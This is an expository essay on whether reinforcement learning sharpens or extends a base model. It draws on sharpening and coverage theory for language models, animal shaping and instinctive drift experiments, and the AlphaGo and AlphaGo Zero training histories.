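Huang and colleagues build a theory of self-improvement on the possibility that a model holds good answers it seldom samples. A language model can quickly compute how likely any given response is, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. In their theory, a model is sharpened when it puts nearly all its probability on the responses that the base model rates most highly. The rating could come from the model acting as a judge or from a majority vote, but their theorems use the base model's log-likelihood. The process adds no outside information, so any improvement has to come from making existing knowledge easier to reach.

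The mathematics follows from the KL-penalised optimum. Replacing the reward with $\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

the base distribution raised to a power. Return to the example in which correct answer A has a probability of 0.02, correct answer B has 0.002, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.978. If 978 different wrong answers have 0.001 each, raising everything to the fourth power gives A a probability of 99.4%. If one wrong answer has the whole 0.978, the same operation makes A practically disappear. Sharpening works when the model scatters its mistakes and fails when it has a favourite mistake. It also increases A's lead over B from 10 to 10,000, whereas the optimum for a 0-or-1 reward would leave the lead unchanged.

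Sampling each token at a low temperature, a common way to make a model's output less random, differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power. Suppose a response can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 0.06. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single continuation. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probabilities to the fourth power before normalizing, the model samples the first opening 84% of the time. Raising whole-response probabilities to the same power instead makes it sample the second more than 99% of the time.

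Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses to each prompt and keeping the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses, in four promising combinations of model and task. The gain in accuracy over greedy decoding ranged from about 2% for Phi3.5-Mini on school mathematics to 19% for the same model on the harder MATH dataset. These figures are favourable because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In other combinations, selecting by likelihood gave lower accuracy than greedy decoding, sometimes because short answers are more likely than long ones and the selected responses skipped the reasoning.

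Sharpening also has a coverage bound. An algorithm that can only sample responses from the base model and compute their likelihoods needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. Huang and colleagues report that their models produced a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts on most prompts, which suggests good coverage. This is weaker evidence for the several tasks that used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, because 50 guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

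On the sharpening account of RLVR, reward training mostly concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favours. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by sampling from a sharpened base model, without any training, and comparing the results with those of a reward-trained model. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu write that Karan and Du's sampling can match or outperform reinforcement learning, and they take this to suggest that reinforcement learning can't improve on a base model unless the model is already highly capable.

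That inference goes further than the evidence. Equal accuracy shows that some of the gains credited to reward were available without it, which weakens the claim that reward taught the model those solutions. But two methods can reach the same accuracy by solving different problems. And success on problems where the base model's preferences were a good guide doesn't show what reward would do where they are misleading, as with the favourite mistake above.

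### Long responses and the likelihood quantile

Coverage becomes a severe obstacle when a response must be correct at every one of many steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse a model that makes $N$ choices in a row, each from $k$ options, with exactly one correct sequence for each prompt. As in Foster and colleagues' work, the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that some setting of the weights scores the correct choice at each step at least $\gamma$ higher than every alternative, as long as the earlier choices were correct.

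Their training method is a variant of policy gradient. It makes one attempt with the current policy and, if that fails, makes more attempts using an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing, up to a limit. Only successes change the weights. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least $\alpha$, the method raises the expected likelihood to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries of about

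$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the familiar wait for a rare success.

The likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ describes how likely the base model is to answer correctly across a whole distribution of prompts. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts have a likelihood below $Q(\varepsilon)$. The number of reward queries needed to reduce the overall error to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/Q(\varepsilon)$, up to a ceiling of $k^N$, the number of possible responses.

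$1/Q$ can jump abruptly as the target error shrinks. Suppose there are 20 steps with 10 options each, and the base model's likelihood is 1/8 on 95% of prompts and no better than uniform guessing on the rest. Lowering the target error from 10% to 1% then reduces the quantile $Q$ from 1/8 to $10^{-20}$, which raises $1/Q$ from 8 to $10^{20}$.

Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for any supervised algorithm in their setting, there is a task on which $Q(\varepsilon)$ is no better than uniform guessing unless the algorithm has seen enough labelled examples to bring the error down to about $\varepsilon$ by itself. On such a task, training with outcome rewards can't efficiently make up for insufficient pretraining.

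Two experiments accompany the theory. One uses an artificial task with 128 steps and 32 options per step, with prompts that fall into 32 clusters. On four of these clusters, the base model's likelihood was below $10^{-12}$, and it was still practically zero after 4,000 rounds of policy gradient with outcome rewards. Each cluster had received about 128,000 attempts, far too few to find a success by chance at that likelihood. Training on the other 28 clusters didn't help either. The design made such transfer unlikely, because the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and the part of the model that processes the prompt shares almost nothing between them.

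The other experiment compared Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 attempts at each. The trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but for small enough $\varepsilon$ both quantiles were zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu took this as a sign that training did not extend the base model's support. Sixty-four attempts are too few to establish that, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of over 4%. The sampling settings also cut off unlikely tokens, which can reduce a small probability to zero.

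### Checking each step

Suppose a process reward shows after every step whether the response is still correct. The learner can then try options for the first step until one passes, keep it, and move on to the second, so the waits for each step add up instead of multiplying. With 10 options per step, one of them correct, and uniform guessing, each step takes 10 tries on average, so 20 steps take 200. With a check only at the end, the average wait is $10^{20}$ complete attempts.

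The advantage depends on how the difficulty is spread over the 20 steps:

| Probability of the right choice | Complete attempts until one succeeds | Single-step tries with a check at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 0.5 at every step | about 1 million | 40 |
| 0.9 at every step | about 8 | 22 |
| 0.9 at 19 steps, 0.001 at one | about 7,400 | about 1,020 |

In the second row, the model gets each step right half the time, so its complete responses are almost never correct, but checking each step makes the problem easy. In the last row, one hard step causes nearly all the trouble, and the model still needs about a thousand tries at that step even when every step is checked. A process reward keeps moderate difficulties from compounding, but it helps little when the solution depends on a single idea that the model almost never has.

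Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove this by replacing the likelihood quantile with a token-level version, which uses the likelihood of the correct token at the step in each response where that likelihood is lowest. For uniform guessing, it is $1/k$ regardless of length. The worst-case number of reward queries falls from the order of $k^N$ to the order of $Nk$, again divided by $\gamma^2$. In the artificial task, process rewards raised the likelihood on the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed.

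The theorem assumes a checker that never errs, and the paper leaves open how to learn an accurate one efficiently. When a problem has only one permitted path, the checker only has to compare prefixes. Judging a partial mathematical proof is much harder because the checker has to determine whether the argument can still be completed.

Foster and colleagues achieve a similar saving using only scores for complete responses. They replace the coverage coefficient with a token-level version, the largest ratio between target and starting probabilities for any single next token. In a 20-token response, this ratio can be 2 at every step while the coefficient for the whole response is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Their multi-turn algorithm works backwards from the last token to the first, sampling new continuations from chosen prefixes and using the final scores to estimate the value of each partial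 response.

The estimates replace the step checker, but they rely on the extra assumption that the optimal policy is itself a linear softmax at each token. This makes the value of a partial response essentially a weighted sum of known features. A reward that is linear over complete responses doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. Where it fails, final scores may give no information about which prefixes are promising, and the search can again require exponential work.

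### How far the worst cases carry over

The lower bounds show that some tasks are this hard, but they rely on extreme constructions. The hidden-response task of Foster and colleagues has a single prompt, so the model can't practice on easier problems, which can help when all problems share parameters. Controlled training runs could test whether such practice also helps a model compose skills.

A deep network can also benefit from changing how it represents a problem during training, but the linear models can't because their features are fixed. Foster and colleagues defend this simplification by citing some evidence that later training changes deep networks in a nearly linear way. This defence is reasonable for short fine-tuning runs but less convincing for long reinforcement learning runs, in which representations have more time to change.

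Assuming only one correct response also exaggerates the difficulty, by an amount that depends on the task. Outcome checkers usually accept any solution that ends in the right answer. If 7 of the 10 options at each of 20 steps are acceptable, uniform guessing succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, which requires many samples but is feasible. If only 3 of the 10 are acceptable, it succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts.

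## Animal experiments: shaping and instinctive drift

Animal trainers also face a long wait for a first success, and they usually shorten it by rewarding easier behavior first. Their experiments showed that an animal can perform a rewarded action reliably for weeks and then lose the behavior even though the reward hasn't changed, a problem that coverage theory doesn't address.

### Emitted behaviour and shaping

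B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who founded the study of operant conditioning, distinguished behaviour that a stimulus elicits from behaviour that an animal emits. Food in a dog's mouth elicits saliva. A pigeon raises its head from time to time, but an observer can't find one stimulus that always comes first. If food follows, the bird makes movements of that kind more often. Skinner called a class of movements defined by its effect an operant. The rate at which an animal emits it before any reward is its operant level, which corresponds roughly to a response's probability under the starting policy.

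To demonstrate the process, Skinner watched how high a hungry pigeon normally held its head and picked a height it rarely reached. Whenever the head rose above that line, he opened a food tray. The bird soon raised its head above the line more often and began to reach greater heights, so he could raise the requirement almost immediately. Within a minute or two, the head seldom dropped below the first line.

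Shaping by successive approximations uses the same effect to build a more complicated act. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first fed it for turning slightly towards the spot from anywhere in the cage. Once it turned more often, he withheld food until it moved a little towards the spot. He then fed it only at positions closer and closer to the wall, then only when its head moved forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. A hungry bird that was used to the box usually learned to peck the spot in two or three minutes. A trainer who waited for the bird to peck the spot without shaping might wait for hours, days or weeks.

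Skinner remarked that the final response has a very low probability at the start, and that it may even be zero in some cases. Shaping is consistent with the support claim even so, because he only fed the bird for something it had just done, and the range of things it did changed between one requirement and the next. Suppose that head height follows a bell curve and the target is five standard deviations above the average. The bird would reach it about once in 3.5 million movements. But about one movement in six rises more than one standard deviation above the average, so a trainer who rewards those movements will see one almost at once. If each stage raises the average by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged, then after four stages the bird will reach the original target about once in six movements.

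The example works only if the bird starts crossing higher lines that have never earned it food. In a table with a separate score for every height, rewarding one height would make all the others less likely. Skinner argued that rewarding one response can make others more likely because different responses share elements, often the same muscles, and reward strengthens an element wherever it occurs. Shaping therefore depends on the same kind of sharing that lets a neural network improve on problems it has never solved. Curricula for training networks use a similar progression.

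Skinner noticed one break in the continuity of the pigeon's behavior. Turning, approaching and stretching blend into one another, but the peck usually appears as a complete unit. He accepted that the peck might be inherited and especially strong in pigeons, but he thought such units were rare, at least among vertebrates. The starting probability could therefore plausibly be zero for the whole sequence ending at that particular spot, but not for pecking itself.

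### Instinctive drift

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the best-known failures of operant conditioning. The Brelands were psychologists who had spent 14 years professionally training animals for zoos, shop displays, fairs and television. They had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, but some failures followed a pattern.

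The trainers taught pigs to pick up large wooden coins, carry them several feet and drop them into a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each portion of food. At first the pigs worked quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with its snout, toss them in the air and root again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day. The trainers suspected a lack of appetite and made the pigs hungrier, which made the problem worse.

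A raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When food required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food but kept getting worse, so the Brelands abandoned the display. They suggested that a wild raccoon might use the same movements to strip the shell from a crayfish.

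Their chickens supplied three cases:

- In one exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule, then pecked the capsule off the end of a slide to a customer. At least 20% of the birds began to seize capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, as a chicken might break a seed pod or kill an insect. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. Nearly always, the trouble started only once the capsules came rolling down the slide. The same birds had pecked stationary capsules without difficulty.
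- In another, a chicken pulled a loop to swing a small baseball bat and earned food if the ball reached the back fence. When the trainers removed the cage for photographs, birds that had performed well jumped onto the field and chased the ball, which they had never been able to reach before.
- The trainers wanted a third group just to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half the birds developed a strong habit of scratching at it, so the trainers added a tune and exhibited a "dancing chicken". One bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours.

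Scratching took effort but didn't delay the third group's food, which came after a fixed time on the platform. The pigs, the raccoon and the capsule-pounding chickens, however, delayed or lost their food. Breland and Breland named the pattern instinctive drift: when an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour close to the trained response, its behaviour moves towards the instinct, even when this delays or prevents reward. They concluded that trainers could no longer assume that animals arrive as blank slates, that species differences don't matter, or that all responses are about equally easy to condition.

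This evidence consists of practitioners' case reports. Breland and Breland chose the cases more or less at random from a larger set of failures, ran no control groups, and reported rates for only some of the chickens. The term "instinctive drift" also describes the drift without explaining why it grows.

Still, the pigs show that a rewarded response can fail to appear for two different reasons. The pigeon did not peck at the spot until shaping produced that response. The pigs had already been banking coins for weeks, so neither a lack of support nor the difficulty of reaching a first success can explain why they began rooting the coins instead. A stronger tendency displaced a response they already had. This also goes beyond the claim about selection among equally rewarded behaviours, because rooting replaced carrying even though it earned less.

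### Pecking without a reward for pecking

A more controlled experiment suggests an explanation. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, briefly lit a key, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, and then delivered food regardless of what the bird did. Pigeons learned to peck the key anyway. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 birds pecked it within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds didn't reliably peck when the food came before the light, or when the two were unrelated.

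Accidental reward can't explain a bird's first peck, since food can only reward a peck that has already happened, but it might explain later ones. To test this, Williams and Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds on each trial and then gave food only if the bird had not pecked the key. As Lewon and Domjan recount, all ten birds trained under this rule from the start learned to peck, and nine of them kept pecking. Other birds, which had first earned food by pecking, slowed down slightly when the rule changed but went on pecking through more than 1,000 trials.

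The usual explanation is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. The light signals food, and a hungry pigeon pecks at signals for food. When the bird happens not to peck, food still follows the light, so the light continues to signal food. Food could also reward a bird for approaching the light without pecking it, so the procedure doesn't remove every effect of reward.

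The same explanation fits the pigs well. Each coin the pig deposited brought food closer, so weeks of successful training also taught it that coins signal food, and it began to treat them as something to root up. This would explain why the problem appeared late and grew with practice, and why extra hunger made it worse. The Brelands' exhibits didn't test this explanation, but the pecking experiments show that a signal for food can sustain behaviour that makes the animal lose food.

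The comparison with policy gradients is weaker here. In a policy gradient, reward only weights the attempt that earned it, whereas food and the signals associated with it also trigger instinctive behaviour in animals. Instinctive drift therefore shows how strong inherited tendencies can be, but it doesn't predict that a network will drift in the same way.

### Behaviourist replies and behaviour systems

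The Brelands' paper pleased biologists and annoyed many of the couple's colleagues. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalls that critics among the behaviour analysts thought the couple were abandoning the field. She says Skinner thought so too at first, but that they later made up.

Skinner's theory already had one way to explain useless behaviour. In 1948, he gave hungry pigeons five seconds of food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did, and nearly every bird developed a stereotyped routine, which he called superstition. He argued that whatever the bird was doing when food arrived became more likely, and so was more likely to coincide with the next delivery. Breland and Breland accepted that this might explain the dancing chicken, but not their other cases. Later experiments in simpler settings cast doubt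 on the explanation. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, several researchers trained pigeons to peck for food and then delivered the food whether or not they pecked. Accidental reward should have kept the birds pecking, but in many cases they almost stopped.

A better reply was to distinguish two kinds of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that making reward depend on the length of a peck changed the frequency of long pecks but not of brief ones. They proposed that brief pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food enhances them directly. On this account, the law that reward selects behaviour holds for long pecks, and anyone who counts all pecks as the same response will misjudge how well it holds. In a companion paper, *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer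 Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key, on which pecks cancelled food, with a white one, on which they made no difference. The birds were sensitive to the rule but still pecked, so their persistence isn't simply a failure to learn that pecking cancels food.

Skinner's own comparison of conditioning with evolution allowed a third reply. He pointed out that consequences alter future behaviour in both, over one lifetime or over many generations. The pig's rooting is then also a product of past consequences, those its ancestors met. That makes instinct compatible with his outlook, but it would not have told a trainer which animals were going to fail. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, developed the comparison further by separating the processes that generate behaviours from the reinforcement that selects among them. They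 applied this distinction to both autoshaping and instinctive drift. On their account, a theory of reward alone is an incomplete theory of learning, because it doesn't explain where the variation comes from.

William Timberlake tried to describe that other half with his behaviour-systems account. Timberlake (2001) argues that the split between general theories of learning and theories tied to an animal's niche, such as his own, has been as persistent and influential as the one between behaviourists and cognitive psychologists. In his view, an animal comes to an experiment with an organised feeding system that runs from general search to focused search to handling and eating food. Reward activates this system, and which part appears depends on what the signal looks like and how soon food follows. A rolling capsule resembles moving prey more than a still one does, so chickens should seize it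 more often, as the Brelands observed. Because one can always find a natural behaviour to match a failure afterwards, such accounts are more convincing when they predict how a change in the signal will change the behaviour.

### The same reward for different actions

Sara Shettleworth's hamster experiments, published in 1973 and 1975, are a cleaner test of whether an action's operant level determines how much reward can increase it. She gave hungry hamsters food for performing one chosen action. Digging, scrabbling at a wall, rearing up on the hind legs and pressing a bar increased. Washing the face, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking changed little or not at all.

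Hunger and strange surroundings both suppress grooming, so the conditions might explain the earlier result. Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, therefore used well-fed animals in their home cages. Twelve hamsters, four per action, received sunflower seeds for rearing in the open, scrabbling or face washing. At first, one second of the action earned one seed. Rearing and scrabbling rose steeply from the start, and those animals routinely collected 90 to 100 seeds or more in a 20-minute session. Face washing rose slightly and gradually, although it had begun at a rate similar to scrabbling.

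In the simplest policy-gradient model, two responses with the same starting probability and the same reward grow equally fast. The hamsters' actions didn't, so something besides the starting rate and the reward must have mattered. Shettleworth had evidence that the hamsters had at least connected washing with seeds. Their washing bouts became shorter over the sessions, and most of the animals began doing strings of very short washes near the feeder. She suggested that starting to wash made a hamster expect food and that this expectation interrupted the washing, but she left open whether this was the whole explanation.

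She then tried nest paper as the reward. Hamsters that earned it for rearing or scrabbling generally collected 50 or more strips per session, while those that earned it for washing averaged fewer than five. Since the washers had few chances to learn, she sprayed five other hamsters with a fine mist, which made them wash as often as the others had reared or scrabbled at the start. Earning paper still didn't increase the total time they spent washing, although two of the five learned to collect it promptly. This shows that making an action more common at the start may not be enough for a reward to increase it further. It doesn't prove that hamsters can't learn to wash for a reward, because paper was a weaker reward than seeds and the groups were small.

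Washing does respond to some consequences. In related experiments, Shettleworth found that punishment affected face washing and scrabbling more than open rearing, so an action that hardly responds to one consequence can respond strongly to another.

### Rewarding novelty

Breland and Breland also mentioned porpoises that swallowed the balls they were supposed to work with. Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) had more success with porpoises by setting a less specific requirement. They rewarded two rough-toothed porpoises for a different movement in each of a series of sessions, so the animals could not keep earning fish with an old one. In one session, the second porpoise abruptly produced four new types of movement. The trainers had not shaped the new movements, and some were not previously known in the species.

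Page and Neuringer (1985) tested whether food rewards could make pigeons vary their behavior. A pigeon made eight pecks, each on a left or a right key. In the most demanding condition, it earned food only if the sequence differed from each of its previous 50. The birds produced highly varied sequences. When they received food at the same rate without having to vary, their sequences became much more repetitive. This comparison separates the effect of requiring variation from the effect of food in general.

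There are only 256 possible sequences, and a bird that pecked left or right at random would satisfy the 50-sequence rule about 82% of the time. The pigeons therefore only needed to choose less predictably between two familiar pecks, without learning a new kind of peck or remembering their last 50 attempts. This is good evidence that rewarding variety can maintain it. The porpoises are better evidence that reward can produce new actions, though there were only two of them, and even their new movements presumably drew on ways they could already move.

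### Repertoires of neural activity

An observer can't easily tell whether an animal can't make a movement or just doesn't. Brain-computer interfaces let experimenters study this question more directly. Electrodes record from neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, and a program called a decoder turns the neurons' activity into cursor movements. The experimenter can change the decoder to change which neural activity the task requires.

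The activity of neighbouring neurons is highly correlated, so a few patterns of joint activity account for most of the variation, and the space they span is called the intrinsic manifold. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) gave monkeys new decoders. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* reports that the animals learned quickly when the new decoder stayed within the manifold, and much more slowly or not at all when it required activity outside it. This boundary may partly reflect how the experimenters measured it. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that most experiments use simple tasks, which could make the activity look more restricted than it is.

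Golub and colleagues (2018) found that during the fast type of learning, the monkeys kept a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and linked those patterns to different cursor movements. This improved control, but less than the best possible use of the same neurons would have.

The repertoire can change with more time, so the limit that Sadtler and colleagues found within a session is not permanent. Oby and colleagues (2019) trained monkeys for several days on decoders that required unfamiliar neural activity. The monkeys produced new activity patterns, and because the decoder fixed exactly how activity moved the cursor, the researchers could attribute the better control to these patterns. But the monkeys could watch the cursor respond throughout each attempt, which gave them far more guidance than a single reward at the end would have.

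## Board games: human games or random play as the start

The builder of a game-playing program can choose its starting policy, whereas an animal trainer has to work with what the animal already does. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built several Go programs that started from human games and one that started from random play. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because the rules determine the winner exactly, the reward stayed the same when the starting policy changed.

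### AlphaGo's human start

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how Silver, Huang and colleagues built it. They began with imitation learning, training a neural network on about 28 million positions from an online Go server to predict the next move of strong amateurs and professionals. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen.

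A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned by REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day and 1.28 million games, it beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. Its opponents were about as good as it was, so every batch of games contained plenty of wins from the start.

The reinforced network next played 30 million games against itself. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. An earlier attempt to train it on complete human games had failed because the network memorised the results.

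AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Each simulation walks down the tree, at every position $s$ taking the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried a move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours untried moves. At the end of each walk, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a fast playout, in which a much simpler policy played the game to the end. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

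The imitation network worked better in the search as the source of $P$, even though the reinforced network was the stronger player. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They offered this as a presumption and did not report testing it, for example by flattening the reinforced network's probabilities before using them. The explanation is plausible, and it would make this an early case of diversity collapse. The reinforced network was, however, a better basis for the value network than the imitation network was.

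Variety matters because, under this formula, the search may never evaluate a good move if training pushes the move's probability too low. Suppose the favourite move has nearly all the probability and an average value of 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and an untried move is given a value of 0. With $c = 5$, the setting AlphaGo used in its first professional match, a search of 1,600 simulations tries the other move only if its probability is above about 0.16%. If its probability is one in 10,000, the search needs about 180,000 simulations before trying it.

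In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Its policy network contributed a great deal to its strength. In DeepMind's internal tournament, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890 with the network and 2,077 with a much simpler pattern-based policy in its place. With a gap that large, the stronger version would win about 99% of games between the two.

A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The network that predicted human play assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game. So even a program that began by copying humans could choose a move that a human would almost never play.

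### How a random start improves

AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games. Its network began with random parameters and produced both the move probabilities and the prediction of the winner. The main change was in how it learned from search. Wollowski (2024) sets out the procedure in a lecturer's summary of the 2017 *Nature* paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
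2. It records the share of simulations that went to each possible move, and usually plays a move that received many.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the recorded shares, and its predictions closer to the result.
5. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaZero, a later version of the same method, used the loss

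$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the result, $v$ the predicted result, $\pi$ the shares from the search, $p$ the network's move probabilities, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small (this $c$ is unrelated to the one in the search formula).

Training the network to match the search's choices raises the probability of a rare but better move faster than the plain policy gradient does. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 1%. If the search finds that the positions after it look promising, it may spend 60% of its simulations there, and the training target for that move immediately becomes 60%. The policy gradient would have weighted the update for that move by its original 1%. The search still has to try the move once, but it can then compare the move's value with the alternatives before choosing what to play. Researchers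 have since used similar combinations of a policy and search to look for mathematical proofs.

At first, the predicted winners are as random as the moves. But every game ends, when both players pass or after 722 moves, and the rules determine the score. Positions close to the end are the easiest to judge, so accurate predictions can appear there first. The search can then find better moves slightly earlier, and those games provide better training data for earlier positions.

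Several features of Go make it feasible to learn from random play. There are at most 361 places to put a stone, so a random network gives each legal move a probability of roughly 0.3% or more. During training, AlphaGo Zero also replaced a quarter of the network's probability at the current position with random noise, concentrated on a few moves at a time. One player wins even when both play terribly, so the learner can get a reward without first finding one correct sequence of a hundred moves. A language model with random weights has none of these advantages when asked for a mathematical proof.

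Even a program that starts from random play has some prior knowledge. Its programmers supplied the exact rules, which the search needs to look ahead, and a network architecture suited to patterns on a grid. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, cautioned that the program might contain implicit knowledge about how to build machines for problems like Go.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The two programs also differed in how they learned, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison.

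### AlphaGo Master against AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. According to the *Nature* paper, it had the same network architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it began training by imitating human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and fast playouts.

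| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero after 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | trained on human games | trained on human games | random |
| Learns from search as Zero does | no | yes | yes |
| Hand-made input features | yes | yes | no |
| Fast playouts in the search | yes | yes | no |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

Zero won its 100-game match against Master 89–11, about the score expected from the 327-point gap in their ratings. It needed 21 days to reach Master's level and continued to improve until the run ended at 40 days. A developer who had stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the human start was better.

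DeepMind didn't publish a learning curve for Master, so nobody outside the company can compare Master and Zero at equal training times. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, has some relevant figures. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours, and a footnote puts the training of both Master and Zero at about 100 times that, which would be about 33 days each. Master therefore probably didn't lose just because its training was much shorter, but the figure is very rough and leaves out how much hardware each run used.

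In a company post called *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the method is more powerful because human knowledge no longer constrains it. The comparison with Master doesn't establish that, because Master's features and playouts may have held it back and there was only one published run of each program. Silver and Hassabis list these differences themselves and credit the change of algorithm with most of the improvement. The ratings fit that view. Master and AlphaGo Lee both started from human games, but Master was 1,119 points stronger, which is more than three times Zero's lead over Master.

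The *Nature* paper also compares the self-taught player with a network that had Zero's architecture but was trained only to predict human moves. The imitation network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional play, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours. This result is weak evidence about whether imitation makes a good starting policy, because the imitation network never received any reinforcement learning.

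Reinforcement learning reached superhuman Go from both random play and human games. Starting from human games may have somewhat limited Master's final strength, but this evidence can't separate that effect from the others. It does show that reinforcement learning with search can exceed the standard of play it starts with.

### Which human moves survived

If two programs with very different starting policies learn the same moves, the reward and the rules probably determined those moves. The starting policy may explain the difference when they learn different moves of about equal value. Go openings offer some evidence of both, because people have studied standard corner sequences, called joseki, for centuries.

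AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know about Go. The *Nature* paper shows five common human joseki (standard corner sequences) that appeared during its training, and its opening and endgame play came to resemble human play in many ways. After three hours of training, it greedily captured stones like a beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. Wollowski notes that it was surprisingly late in learning to handle ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. Master used AlphaGo's hand-made features, which included whether a move would win a ladder, so it had this information from the start.

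Zero also dropped some of the sequences it had found. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was weak. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, a standard human sequence in which a player enters an opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Later, Zero played a new variation of that invasion more often.

Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the *Nature* paper, went through a similar change. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, an analysis on a Go website, describes two replies to this invasion. The simpler one appeared about a third of the way through the training period covered, was most popular at about two-thirds, and then declined as a more elaborate reply replaced it. The program was already using the simpler reply often, so this is a case of a better alternative displacing an established move. Search helped because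 it could compare the two replies directly.

A sequence missing from a program's final games is harder to interpret. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, another 361points post, notes that a traditional human wedging move against a double attack on a corner never occurs in the published AlphaGo games. Zero may have found the move early and discarded it, or never explored it seriously, and the final games alone don't show which.

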